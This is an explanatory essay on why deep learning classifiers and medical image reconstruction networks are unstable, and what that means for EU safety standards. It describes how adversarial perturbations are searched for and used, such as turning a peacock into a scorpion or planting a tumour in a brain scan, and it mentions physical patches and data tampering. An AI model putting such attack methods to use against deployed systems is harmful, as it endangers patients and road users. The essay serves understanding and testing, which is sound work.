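# Unstable deep learning models and safety standards for high-risk AI

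## What stability means and what safety regulators ask for

A deep learning model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Hospitals use such models to read scans, and carmakers use them to recognise what is on the road. Many of these models are unstable, meaning that a change to the input that no person would notice can completely change the output. Under safety law, the maker of a scanner or a car is expected to show that the product works in the conditions where it will be used, which is hard to do when the model is unstable.

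*A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, by Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin, illustrates instability with a photograph of a peacock. SqueezeNet, an 18-layer image-recognition network trained on over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, labelled the photograph correctly. An algorithm with access to the network's internal numbers then adjusted the pixels very slightly. The two pictures look identical to the eye, but SqueezeNet labelled the adjusted one a scorpion. Similar adjustments produced the labels "Rottweiler" and "toaster". This took little effort, because the only significant change Bastounis and colleagues made to a published demonstration program was to type in a new target category. They say they did not pick the example for effect, since experiments suggest that every convolutional network (the family to which SqueezeNet belongs) has this weakness on almost any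 image.

Mislabelling a peacock is harmless, but the same fault in a medical scanner could give different diagnoses for two images that a radiologist cannot tell apart, so a doctor checking the image would not notice anything wrong. In a car, there may be nobody checking. Desmond Higham's *Can We Rely on AI?* (2023) lists driving systems that misread a stop sign as a speed limit sign after someone adds a little graffiti, and imaging algorithms that insert details that are not present in the patient.

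### How to measure a small change

A neural network is a mathematical function that takes numbers as input and returns numbers as output. For a photograph, the input x is a long list of brightness values. Each layer of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds constants, and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as replacing every negative number with zero. The last layer of SqueezeNet gives 1,000 scores, one per category, and the label is the category with the highest score. Training adjusts the weights until the scores fit a set of labelled examples. These examples constrain the function at those photographs, but its output for inputs between them depends on the weights that training happened to reach.

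A perturbation is a change to an input, Δx, with a size that follows from a stated rule. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, define the two rules that matter most here. One takes the largest change to any single value:

‖Δx‖∞ = max |Δxᵢ|

The other, the Euclidean length, combines all the changes:

‖Δx‖₂ = √(Δx₁² + Δx₂² + … + Δxₙ²)

The largest change to any single value and the Euclidean length of all the changes can rank perturbations in opposite orders. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 values, here scaled from 0 to 1. If every value shifts by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, the largest change is about 0.004 and the Euclidean length is about 1.5. If instead one value goes from 0 to 1 and the rest stay the same, both measures equal 1. The single-value change is therefore 255 times as large as the first perturbation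 by the largest-change measure, but smaller by the Euclidean measure. Neither measures what a person can see. Bastounis and colleagues point out that what counts as small is a choice. Some researchers instead scale each change to the pixel's own value, to avoid smudging plain backgrounds. A laboratory cannot test compliance with a regulation on "small perturbations" unless the regulation specifies a measure and a numerical limit.

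Numerical analysts, who study how errors spread through calculations, had a theory of such sensitivity long before deep learning. *What Is a Condition Number?* (Higham, 2020) describes its central quantity, the condition number, which compares the relative change in the output with the relative change in the input, in the worst case and for very small changes. For a function of one variable, it is |x f′(x) / f(x)|. The logarithm has a condition number of about 0.14 at x = 1,000, where it is well conditioned and a 0.1% error in x hardly matters. At x = 1.001 the condition number is about 1,000, so the function is ill conditioned and the same 0.1% error can double the answer. Because the condition number describes the worst case, many small changes at an ill-conditioned point may still do no damage.

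Bastounis and colleagues treat the peacock as a case of ill conditioning, but it differs from the logarithm. The logarithm of a number just above 1 is close to zero, so even a tiny error in the logarithm is large by comparison, and better software would not change that. In the peacock example, the sensitivity comes from the fitted function rather than the task, because a peacock does not become a scorpion when a few pixels shift by an invisible amount.

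The condition number describes one input at a time. A Lipschitz constant covers all of them. A function f satisfies the Lipschitz inequality with constant L if, for every pair of inputs x and y,

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L|x − y|

where the bars stand for size under whichever rule applies. The Lipschitz constant is the smallest L that works. If L is 3, then moving the input by 0.01 moves the output by at most 0.03, wherever one starts. For a smooth function of one variable, L is simply the steepest slope anywhere on the curve.

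Luo and colleagues correct earlier papers on the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Those papers gave its Lipschitz constant as 1, but the true value is 1/4. The old figure is a valid upper limit, but the usual quick estimate for a whole network multiplies the constants of its layers, so a fourfold overestimate in each of ten such layers grows to a factor of about a million.

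A label cannot obey the inequality, because it jumps from "peacock" to "scorpion" with nothing in between. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, therefore apply the inequality to the scores. If the scores can only change slowly as the input changes, and the highest score is well ahead of the others, a small perturbation cannot change the label. They note that every feed-forward network made of standard layers, apart from the attention layers common in language models, has a finite Lipschitz constant. However, nobody knows the value of that constant after ordinary training.

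### Stability and the properties near it

A model is stable at an input, up to a size ε, if no perturbation of size ε or less changes its output, or changes it by more than a small tolerance. Machine-learning researchers, including Brau and colleagues, tend to call this robustness. In engineering and law, robustness has a broader meaning that includes stability. It is a system's ability to maintain its level of performance when conditions vary.

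Accuracy is the share of test inputs a model gets right, and an unstable model can have very high accuracy. The invented figures below describe two models tested on the same 10,000 images, with a fixed limit on the size of the perturbation.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Right, and no perturbation within the limit changes the answer | 300 | 9,000 |
| Right, but some perturbation within the limit changes the answer | 9,600 | 500 |
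| Wrong on the unaltered image | 100 | 500 |
| **Accuracy** | **99%** | **95%** |
| **Right and stable** | **3%** | **90%** |

A buyer who saw only the accuracy line would choose Model A. Brau and colleagues call the last line robust accuracy. It is much harder to measure than accuracy, which takes one run per image, because it depends on every perturbation within the limit, and there are far too many to try.

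Stability also does not imply accuracy. A model that labels every scan "healthy" is perfectly stable but medically useless. If a model confidently mislabels an image, a proof of stability guarantees only that it gives the same wrong label to slightly altered versions of that image.

Reliability concerns the whole system over time. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) defines it as performing an intended function dependably over a stated period, under stated operating conditions, with clear evidence. In its example, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. No single component seems to have failed, and no one perturbed anything.

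A system can also be unreliable when the input does not change. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. They covered 15 models released from early 2024 to mid-2026 and ran each agent five times on each task. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again, and reliability improved only slightly while accuracy rose considerably. Many agents were also sensitive to wording, which is closer to instability in the strict sense. A dependable system would treat "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" as the same request.

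Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, give the example of a hospital that upgrades its X-ray machine, after which new images may differ from the old in format or presentation. Nobody chose this change to make the model fail, and it may be large and plainly visible, so a model that is stable under invisible perturbations can still fail on the new images. It can then keep failing for every patient until someone notices.

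Resistance to attack concerns deliberate threats. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose, often imperceptibly, to make the model get it wrong, as with the adjusted peacock. Attackers can also make larger changes. Bastounis and colleagues mention coloured spectacles that fool facial recognition and printed A4 sheets that a person can wear to mislead a detector. An attacker may also tamper with the training data or steal the model, and stability under small perturbations does not prevent theft. The distinction between accident and intent matters legally because Article 15 of the EU's AI Act treats the two in separate paragraphs, although a model's mathematical sensitivity to small changes is the same whether or not anyone exploits it.

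### From a legal duty to a test

Regulators rarely write engineering numbers into a statute. They usually set a broad duty and translate it in steps into something measurable, as the European Union does in its product rules. The European Commission's official handbook to these rules is *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022). According to ICAEW (2022), a British accountants' institute, the guide is not legally binding but is key to interpreting the rules, and it applies mainly to goods that carry the CE mark, including machinery, toys, drones and medical equipment.

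The law sets an essential requirement that a patient hoist, the machine that lifts people out of hospital beds, must be safe in its intended use. A technical standard supplies the test, for example that the arm must hold 250 kg for twenty minutes without bending permanently (these figures are again invented). Nolte and colleagues explain that standards lay down performance levels, terminology and test methods, and that using them is voluntary. A European standard that the Commission has accepted becomes a harmonised standard. If a product follows it, authorities presume that the product meets the law on the points the standard covers, which is called a presumption of conformity. A manufacturer may take another route but must then show that its product meets the law without that presumption, so most have good reason to follow the standard.

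The next step is conformity assessment, in which the maker, or for some products an outside body, shows that the product meets the requirements. The maker draws up technical documentation, signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE mark. BSI's *Updated guidance on implementation of EU product rules* lists these elements along with rules on the competence of assessment bodies, which matter because the reliability of a test report depends on the laboratory that produced it.

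A hoist that passes can still tip over on a sloping floor or trap a finger. The risk that remains after the safety measures is called the residual risk, and someone has to decide whether to accept it. For aviation, Rabanser and colleagues cite a US Federal Aviation Administration target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. For many other products the judgement is less exact, and it depends on the benefit to the user as well as the harm.

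After a product is sold, authorities monitor the market and manufacturers collect reports of failures. Pan and colleagues stress that, for AI systems, such reports must be compared with the number of systems in use. The same applies to hoists, where twelve complaints are far more worrying if a hundred are in use than if a hundred thousand are. The law firm Mason Hayes & Curran notes that, under the Blue Guide, a manufacturer must foresee the risks of built-in software in its first risk assessment, and that a product modified so substantially that it counts as new must be reassessed against the essential requirements. Pan and colleagues apply similar reasoning to learned models, because evidence about one version may not hold for the next.

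### What one passed test supports

The standard for the hoist works because stress in the steel arm rises with the load. An arm that holds 250 kg will also hold 80 kg, so nobody needs to test every smaller load separately. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) observed that continuous functions describe the components of traditional engineering. Such systems "can contain no hidden surprises" because small changes in input cause correspondingly small changes in output. Engineers can therefore analyse the design, test that the parts stay within their operating range, and trust the result. Parnas thought that software was different because its functions are not continuous and it has far too many possible states to test one by one.

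A neural network fits neither half of his contrast, because its scores are usually continuous, like the bending of a beam, but it can still behave in surprising ways. Continuity guarantees only that *sufficiently* small changes have small effects. How small they must be depends on the Lipschitz constant, and for a steep function they may have to be too small for the eye to detect.

A classifier that withstands a large perturbation may still fail under a smaller one, whereas a hoist that holds 250 kg should also hold a 60 kg patient. Bastounis and colleagues report that classifiers typically withstand random perturbations far better than chosen ones, so a model may pass under heavy random noise and fail under a much fainter pattern picked out by an algorithm. Testing a large sample of images does support a claim about the average error rate on similar images, but not about every image close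 to them, and a correct result on one peacock image is little evidence that the model will classify a nearly identical one correctly.

Desmond Higham argues that standards need to define terms such as robustness and safety in enough detail to withstand mathematical scrutiny. A definition of stability would have to specify which inputs it covers, how to measure a perturbation, how large the perturbation may be, and what share of answers must survive it.

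## The instability findings in medical image reconstruction

Some of the most detailed evidence on instability comes from medical imaging, where a network produces the image itself rather than a label for it. An MRI scanner records radio signals, and a computer works out the image from them. Each measurement gives the strength of one striped pattern, coarse or fine, that runs across the whole image, and the patterns add up to the image. Recording all of them takes a long time, so hospitals shorten the scan by recording only some. A CT scanner measures how much X-ray passes through the body along many lines, and using fewer lines exposes the patient to less radiation.

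In both cases the standard model is

y = Ax + e

where x is the list of pixel values, A is a matrix that describes the scanner, y is the list of measurements and e is noise. The difficulty is that y is shorter than x. Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2020), in *The troublesome kernel*, give a typical MRI case with 65,536 pixels and 16,384 measurements. Many different images then fit the same data. A scanner that recorded only the sum of two pixels, for example, would return 10 for the pairs (10, 0), (5, 5) and (0, 10), and an algorithm would need some other knowledge to choose between them.

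Classical methods get that knowledge from a general fact about pictures, which is that most of them are smooth in most places and have few edges. This approach is called sparse regularisation. One version, total-variation (TV) minimisation, looks for the image with the least change between neighbouring pixels among all those that fit the measurements:

minimise ‖∇x‖₁ subject to ‖Ax − y‖₂ ≤ η

Here ∇x lists the differences between neighbouring pixels, ‖·‖₁ adds up their absolute sizes, and η is the noise level. Another version describes the image with wavelets, small wave-like building blocks of different sizes, and looks for an image that needs only a few of them. *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks* (Genzel, Macdonald and März, 2020) explains that, for suitable scanners and images, the error of such a method is provably at most a small constant times η.

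Developers train a reconstruction network on complete earlier scans. They delete some of the measurements from each scan and adjust the network f until f(y), the image it produces from the remaining measurements y, is close to the complete image on average. Some networks clean up a crude first image, while others alternate between cleaning up the image and adjusting it to fit the measurements better. Both kinds learn their assumptions about a knee or a brain from the training scans, and nobody writes those assumptions down.

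### The tests of 2020

In *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, Antun, Renna and colleagues (2020) tested for three kinds of failure in six networks that other researchers had published in 2017 and 2018.

To test for tiny perturbations, they wrote a program that starts from an image x and searches for a change r that makes

‖f(Ax + Ar) − f(Ax)‖

large while keeping ‖r‖ small. The program improves r step by step, so stopping it early gives a fainter perturbation. For the test of small details, they added playing-card symbols or the words "CAN U SEE IT" to a scan and checked whether these survived. Finally, they gave the networks more measurements than in training, which ought to help.

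| Network | Scan and amount measured | Training images | Tiny perturbation | Small added detail | More measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUTOMAP | MRI, 60% | Brains | Severe distortion | Kept | Cannot accept them |
| DAGAN | MRI, 20% | Brains | Not shown | Badly blurred | Worse image |
| Deep MRI | MRI, 33% | Hearts | Severe artefacts | Kept | Better image |
| MRI-VN | MRI with 15 coils, 15% | Knees | Substantial artefacts | Partly degraded | No improvement |
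| Ell 50 | CT, 50 viewing angles | Drawn ellipses | Not shown | Lost | Much worse image |
| Med 50 | CT, 50 viewing angles | Medical scans | Severe artefacts, though less unstable | Not shown | Worse image |

For Deep MRI, the strongest perturbation produced an image that any doctor would reject. The faintest one is more worrying because it was invisible in the original image yet produced an artefact that could pass for anatomy. AUTOMAP at first reproduced a heart symbol, but the symbol faded away as the perturbation grew, and the result resembled an ordinary noisy scan. Antun and colleagues also ran classical methods on the perturbed data, and the perturbations that ruined the Deep MRI and MRI-VN images had no visible effect on the classical reconstructions.

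The failure with extra measurements matters in practice because operators of some Philips scanners can change the amount of data collected for each scan. A network trained at 25% sampling might produce a poorer image at 35%, whereas a classical method would normally produce a better one. Antun and colleagues concluded that a manufacturer might need hundreds of networks to cover every setting.

Antun and colleagues present their results mostly as pictures, along with a plot of image quality against the amount of data. The pictures show that the failures exist but not how often they would occur in a hospital. When the researchers added random noise to the faintest Deep MRI perturbation, at a quarter of its size, the artefact stayed. Harmful perturbations therefore fill a region around the one the search found, and ordinary noise has some chance of landing in it, though that chance could be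 extremely small.

Antun and colleagues offered their software to researchers and to government agencies such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices, to check networks before use. They also argued that each network needs its own large statistical test to establish whether its artefacts are rare. They wrote that instabilities alone should not rule out deep learning in this field.

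### Why fine detail costs stability

Antun and colleagues called their result paradoxical because networks were unstable at reconstructing images, a task for which stable methods already exist. Some instability is expected in a classifier, whose output has to jump from one label to another somewhere. Gottschling and colleagues, who include three of the same researchers, traced the instability in reconstruction to pairs of images that produce nearly identical scanner measurements.

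Suppose that x and x′ are two such images, and that a method f recovers each of them with an error of at most η. The two outputs must then be almost as far apart as the images:

‖f(Ax) − f(Ax′)‖ ≥ ‖x − x′‖ − 2η

Dividing by the distance between the measurements gives

‖f(Ax) − f(Ax′)‖ / ‖Ax − Ax′‖ ≥ (‖x − x′‖ − 2η) / ‖Ax − Ax′‖

The left-hand side is the factor by which f magnifies a change in the measurements, and the method's Lipschitz constant is at least this large. The factor is large when the measurements are nearly the same but the images are not.

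Gottschling and colleagues compare two brain images that are identical except that one contains a small tumour. The images are 0.4 apart, but their measurements differ by only 0.0056, because the scanner records mainly coarse patterns and a small tumour shows up mainly in fine ones. A method that recovers both images to within 0.0056 must magnify some measurement errors about 70 times, and one that recovers them to within 0.05 must still magnify some about 54 times. Gottschling and colleagues trained a network on the two images and found small perturbations that made the tumour appear in the healthy brain and disappear from the other. The classical method missed the tumour altogether.

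Neither method would work well for a patient with that tumour. Requiring the output to match the measurements does not help either, because both images match them almost equally well. The only real remedy is for the scanner to record data that distinguishes the two cases.

The inequality applies to every reconstruction method, not only neural networks, but it constrains them only if such pairs exist among realistic scans. If real brains never differed only in ways the scanner misses, a network could be both accurate and stable, though training might not find it. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how unstable networks are in practice, and the 2020 experiments had a gap.

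### Searching for the classical method's weak points

Antun and colleagues searched for perturbations that harm networks, then tried the same perturbations on classical methods. They did not search for perturbations that harm the classical methods, so their test may have made those methods look more stable than they are.

Genzel and colleagues ran both searches. They trained more than 25 networks, which took over two years of computing time on graphics processors, and compared them with TV minimisation on artificial signals, handwritten digits, drawn ellipses and real knee scans. The knee scans came from fastMRI, a public New York University collection that is also used for a competition in fast MRI reconstruction. In the table below, UNet cleans up a crude image, while ItNet alternates cleaning with checks against the measurements. The table shows the average error over 30 knee images as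 a percentage of the size of the true image, and the noise as a percentage of the size of the measurements.

| Worst noise found | TV minimisation | UNet | ItNet |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 8.39% | 8.18% | 7.08% |
| 1% | 10.34% | 8.67% | 7.67% |
| 2.5% | 12.96% | 9.84% | 9.20% |

The networks were slightly more accurate than TV minimisation at first and lost less accuracy as the noise grew. Random noise did far less damage to every method than noise found by search. On the ellipses at 8% noise, ItNet had an error of 2.5% with random noise and 19% with noise found by search. TV minimisation had errors of 5.5% and 20.7%.

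Genzel and colleagues attribute much of the earlier instability to training without noise. They added fresh random noise to their own networks' training data at every pass, a technique called jittering. Without it, ItNet's error on a handwritten digit rose sharply at about 15% worst-case noise, and a CT network magnified distortions that were almost invisible at 1%. This mistake is easy to make with medical data sets because researchers usually simulate a fast scan by deleting measurements from a complete one. The target image comes from the same recording, so the two agree perfectly, noise included, and a network trained on them doesn't learn to handle small measurement errors.

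This probably doesn't fully explain the 2020 results. According to Antun and colleagues, AUTOMAP was trained on data with added noise and still failed. The choice of measurements also matters. When Genzel and colleagues switched from a star-shaped sampling pattern to the vertical lines used in the fastMRI competition, both TV minimisation and a network produced line-shaped artefacts, even though the new pattern recorded more data (about 23% against 17%).

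Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel (2021) reached a similar conclusion with a different experiment in *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing*. Using ten knee images with a quarter of the usual measurements, they searched for perturbations against each of four methods: two trained networks (U-net and the more advanced VarNet), a wavelet-based classical method, and an untrained network fitted to each scan separately. They then tested every perturbation on all four methods. Perturbations found for the classical method badly damaged its images but did little to U-net's, and the reverse was also true. So classical methods resisted perturbations in 2020 at least partly because nobody had searched for perturbations against them.

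Neither team could prove that its search had found the worst perturbation. The searches can get stuck, so a method may look stable only because the search missed a more damaging perturbation. Darestani and colleagues therefore declined to rank the four methods by their sensitivity to perturbations.

They also tested changes that happen without any search. In one test, they applied methods set up on fastMRI knee scans to 18 knee scans from a Stanford collection with thinner slices and a different recording technique. In others, they switched between knees and brains, or picked the 100 hardest images from a set of 995. In each test, all four methods lost a similar amount of quality, and the best method usually stayed the best. But some brain scans still had visible artefacts when reconstructed by networks trained on knees, and VarNet worked on the Stanford scans only after the researchers had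 adjusted the scans' resolution by hand.

Whether a small injury is visible matters more to a patient than the average error over the whole image. Darestani and colleagues measured the error just around the marked abnormality in 22 knee images. VarNet did best, followed by U-net, the untrained network and the classical method, the same order as for overall image quality. This counts against the idea that networks score well by sacrificing small details. However, the sample is small, and a low pixel error does not ensure that a radiologist would spot the injury.

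Trained networks took all the leading places in the fastMRI competition in 2019 and 2020. Yet Darestani and colleagues point to one image from the competition in which every participating network failed to show a torn meniscus, a knee cartilage injury that may need surgery. Genzel and colleagues also mention failures of this kind, and say that the cause could be instability or that the reduced measurements may not have captured the detail.

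A classifier that takes reconstructed images as input can fail even when the reconstruction is stable. Genzel and colleagues attached a digit classifier to several reconstruction methods and searched for noise that would make the combined system misclassify digits. Above a certain noise level, the classifier got every digit wrong, including those reconstructed by TV minimisation, although a person could still read them. A hospital that passes its scans to a diagnostic model therefore has to test the reconstruction method and the model together.

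The 2020 findings have not held up as a general comparison of deep learning with classical methods. Networks trained with noise can match or outperform TV minimisation, even when tested with noise chosen to degrade their reconstructions. The trade-off between detail and stability still holds because it applies to both kinds of method.

### Invented and missing structures

Two of the original researchers, Gottschling and Hansen, have since moved from studying instability to studying hallucinations, which are realistic details in a reconstruction that are not in the patient. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) proves that jittering gives no protection against hallucinations, because a stable method can still be wrong. The paper does not dispute that jittering can make a network stable.

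If two realistic images fit the same measurements to within the noise and are a distance D apart, any single image a method returns must be at least D/2 away from one of them. In the tumour example, D is 0.4. If the scanner's noise can reach 0.0056, the same measurements could come from either patient, so any single answer is wrong by at least 0.2 for one of them. A very stable method gives almost the same answer whatever the noise, so it makes the same mistake every time. Iagaru and colleagues accept that training with noise may sometimes prevent hallucinations indirectly, by making the method less accurate.

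They demonstrated the effect by training networks to sharpen blurred handwritten digits, leaving the digits 1, 3 and 4 out of the training set. Without noise, the network produced no hallucinations on the first 100 test images. Hallucinations became more frequent and more serious as the noise increased. In one case, the network reconstructed a 4 as a 9. Across 50 noisy versions of that image, the output always stayed closer to the 9 than to the 4, so a test that measured only changes in the output would have passed the network.

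The same limit applies to diffusion models, which start from random noise and turn it step by step into an image that fits the measurements. Different runs can give different images, and some researchers treat disagreement between them as a warning sign. Iagaru and colleagues point out that agreement can be misleading, because the runs are not guaranteed to cover all the realistic possibilities. If every run produces a similar image that fits the measurements, but quite different images would also fit, the model will hallucinate for some patient. It can avoid this only by producing the full range of possible images, which might mean giving the doctor some with a lesion and some without.

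These failures can occur without anyone searching for a perturbation, and there is some evidence of them in ordinary scanning. Iagaru and colleagues cite a clinical evaluation by Hakim and colleagues of Deep Resolve Boost, a learned reconstruction product, on accelerated MRI scans. Image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of cases, but 84.8% of the accelerated sequences contained new artefacts, often in the brainstem and deep grey matter, so a product can score well on overall quality and still regularly add false features. Most of the artefacts would not lead to a wrong diagnosis. In two patients, however, new marks in the temporal lobes could have been mistaken for disease, and other images from the same examinations showed that there was no lesion. These figures compare a fast scan plus a network with a standard scan, so they do not separate the effect of the network from that of the missing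 measurements.

The risk depends on how much of the scan is missing. Haller (2025), in *The current status of AI accelerated MRI techniques in clinical use*, warns that very high acceleration rates can create false lesions or erase real ones. Darestani and colleagues tested fourfold acceleration but note that hospitals often use only twofold, which leaves less to fill in.

Recent clinical results also show benefits. In *Super-resolution deep learning reconstruction improves brain MRI quality and detection of metastases*, Asari, Yasaka and colleagues (2025) had three readers examine scans from 47 patients. They found that a network that sharpens the image improved the detection of tumours that had spread to the brain, compared with another learned method. The study does not show how either method compares with a classical one.

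Iagaru and colleagues propose a way for a doctor to check whether the measurements behind a particular scan support a particular detail. Suppose a reconstruction shows a cyst. The user replaces it with normal tissue, keeping only the part of that change that the scanner cannot detect, so that the edited image still fits the measurements. If the result looks like a realistic scan without a cyst, the user cannot tell from the measurements whether the cyst is real. If the edit leaves an obviously unnatural patch, the measurements support the cyst. The check requires an accurate linear model of the scanner and someone to judge what looks realistic. It also tests only one detail at a time, and the user has to suspect that detail first.

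## Why trained networks are unstable and what can be guaranteed

Missing measurements explain much of the instability in medical imaging, but they do not explain why SqueezeNet classified a peacock as a scorpion, because it received the whole photograph. The error arose partly because a photograph has so many pixels that changes that are each too small to see can add up to a large change in the network's score.

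### How small changes add up

The simplest classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

An input belongs to class A if the score is zero or more, and to class B otherwise. Suppose that someone wants to lower the score and may change each input value by at most ε. The best strategy is to lower every value that has a positive weight and raise every value that has a negative one. All the changes then push the score the same way, and together they move it by

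ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has n = 150,528 values. Let every weight have the same absolute size, |w|, and let ε be 1/255, one brightness step. The worst pattern of changes moves the score by n/255 ≈ 590 times |w|. If each value goes up or down at random, most of the changes cancel out, and the score typically moves by √n/255 ≈ 1.5 times |w|. Both patterns change every value by the same invisible amount, but the worst one moves the score √n ≈ 388 times as far, so a classifier could withstand thousands of random patterns and still fail on the first deliberately chosen one.

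The ratio is this large only because the weights are equal. If a single pixel carried nearly all the weight, a chosen change and a random one would have almost the same effect.

Whether a shift of 590 times |w| changes the label depends on the size of the score. For pixel values of about 0.5, if the signs of the weights are unrelated to the image, positive and negative terms mostly cancel and the score is typically about 194 times |w|, which the shift easily reverses. If every weight had the sign that favours the correct class, the score would be about 75,000 times |w|, and the shift would be less than 1% of it. Trained classifiers fall somewhere in between, so the calculation shows how an invisible change can flip a label but does not prove that such a change always exists.

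### From one layer to many

A deep network is not linear, but Bastounis and colleagues point out in their survey that smooth functions respond almost linearly to small changes. For a score f,

f(x + Δx) ≈ f(x) + Δx₁ ∂f/∂x₁ + … + Δxₙ ∂f/∂xₙ

The slopes ∂f/∂xᵢ take the place of the weights. Anyone who has the network can calculate all of them with little compute, using much the same procedure as training.

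A network with several scores has a table of slopes, with one row for each score and one column for each input value. This table is the Jacobian, J. In a plain feed-forward network with L layers, counting the input as the first, the chain rule gives

J = D_L W_L D_{L−1} W_{L−1} ⋯ D₂ W₂

Each W is the weight matrix of one layer, and each D is a diagonal matrix that holds the slope of the nonlinear function at each neuron. Write ‖W‖₂ for the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector, and K for the steepest slope of the nonlinear function. Then

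‖J‖₂ ≤ K^(L−1) ‖W₂‖₂ ‖W₃‖₂ ⋯ ‖W_L‖₂

The right-hand side does not depend on the input, so it bounds the network's sensitivity at every input. If this bound is small, small changes to the input are guaranteed to cause only small changes in the output.

This bound is usually far too large, because the product is reached only if every layer stretches the same perturbation by its maximum factor. For example, one layer might stretch the first coordinate tenfold and shrink the second to a tenth, and the next layer might do the reverse. Each has a norm of 10, so the bound is 100, but together they leave every vector unchanged. For ten such pairs, the bound is 10²⁰ and the true factor is still 1. The nonlinear functions add to the overestimate, because a neuron that replaces a negative number with zero has a slope of zero there and blocks the perturbation, but the bound counts it at full slope.

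Developers can keep the bound low by limiting the weights during training. But a low Lipschitz constant for the scores does not by itself make the labels stable, as von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Price of Robustness*. Multiplying all the final scores by 0.001 reduces the Lipschitz constant a thousandfold but leaves every label and every adversarial example unchanged. A regulator who set a maximum Lipschitz constant would achieve nothing, since any developer could comply by rescaling the scores. The gap between the top two scores divided by the Lipschitz constant is a better measure, because rescaling does not change this ratio.

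### Random points on a sphere

Another line of argument concerns the data and applies to every classifier, whatever its design. The survey by Bastounis and colleagues gives a simple version. Scatter points at random over a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions. Points with x₁ > 0, the northern hemisphere, belong to class A, and the rest belong to class B. The squares of the n coordinates add up to 1, so x₁² is 1/n on average. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a positive quantity can greatly exceed its average, gives

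P(x₁² ≥ a) ≤ 1/(na)

With n = 10,000 and a = 0.01, the right-hand side is 1%, so at most 1% of the points are further than 0.1 from the boundary between the hemispheres. The true share is far smaller, because x₁ has a standard deviation of only 0.01. For comparison, two random points on the sphere are typically about 1.4 apart.

This explanation of the peacock example has a serious flaw. A classifier should change its answer when a point crosses the equator, because the point's true class changes, but a peacock with slightly altered pixels is still a peacock. Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2025), in *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI*, similarly object that an earlier theorem about arbitrary classifiers does not distinguish changes that matter to people from changes they cannot perceive.

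A result by Gilmer and colleagues, which the survey also describes, avoids this flaw. They put the two classes on two spheres, one inside the other, so that a small step never changes the true class, and asked how far a typical point is from the nearest misclassified point. Suppose the classifier is wrong on 1% of a sphere of radius 1 in 10,000 dimensions. The errors are hardest to reach if they all lie in one round cap. Even then, the cap begins only about 0.023 from the equator, so at least half of all points are within about 0.023 of an error. Reducing the error rate to one in a million, a factor of ten thousand, only about doubles that distance, to 0.048.

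Photographs are not random points on a sphere, because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. They may lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. If that surface had 50 dimensions, Markov's inequality would put the share of points further than 0.1 from the equator at no more than 200%, which is no restriction. Von Berg and colleagues accept that the surface's dimension may be the one that matters, and they leave open whether real data concentrate as such theorems require.

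Human vision also poses a difficulty for any theorem that covers every classifier. People recognise peacocks accurately, and invisible changes do not mislead them, so an accurate and stable way of classifying photographs seems to exist. The comparison is imperfect because nobody can search a person's visual system for weak points as thoroughly as an algorithm searches a network. A regulator could still cite the sphere results as a reason to expect instability in models with many inputs and to ask every developer about it, but the results do not prove that any particular product is unstable. Bastounis and colleagues acknowledge a gap between the theorems and practice, although they want regulation to take the theorems into account.

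### Stable networks that training misses

Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić prove that training can fail to find a stable network for a task even when one exists. Their proof uses specially constructed data.

Their data points form a numbered sequence, and the labels alternate between 0 and 1. The first coordinate of point k is roughly 1/k, so the points crowd towards zero, and the true label depends only on this coordinate. The second coordinate is 0 for odd-numbered points and a tiny number δ for even-numbered ones, so a network can label every point correctly by looking only at the second coordinate. Such a network will also label new data from the same source perfectly, but changing the second coordinate by δ reverses its answer, and δ can be arbitrarily small.

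A stable network has to use the first coordinate, where the label switches at every step. The theorem concerns networks that use ReLU, the operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. Along a straight line, a layer of N such neurons creates at most N + 1 stretches on which the output is itself a straight line, so a whole network has at most

(N₁ + 1)(N₂ + 1) ⋯ (N_{L−1} + 1)

stretches. On each one the output only rises or only falls, and it can cross the threshold between the labels at most once. If there are many more points than stretches, the network must get some of them wrong.

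The theorem follows from this count. For a fixed number of layers and neurons, and enough data drawn from the constructed source, some network of that size will, with high probability, fit all the training and validation data. Yet every network of that size, however anyone trains it, gives wrong answers at or extremely close to some of those data points. One tiny change, to at most two coordinates, exposes all these errors at once. A network of a different size, which depends on the data, is correct at every data point and in a small region around it.

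Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić conclude that more data cannot cure instability in general, and neither can adversarial training, which trains a network on perturbed examples, if the network's size stays fixed. They add that present AI techniques "may be illegal in certain key sectors". The conditions of their theorem make it too narrow to support that.

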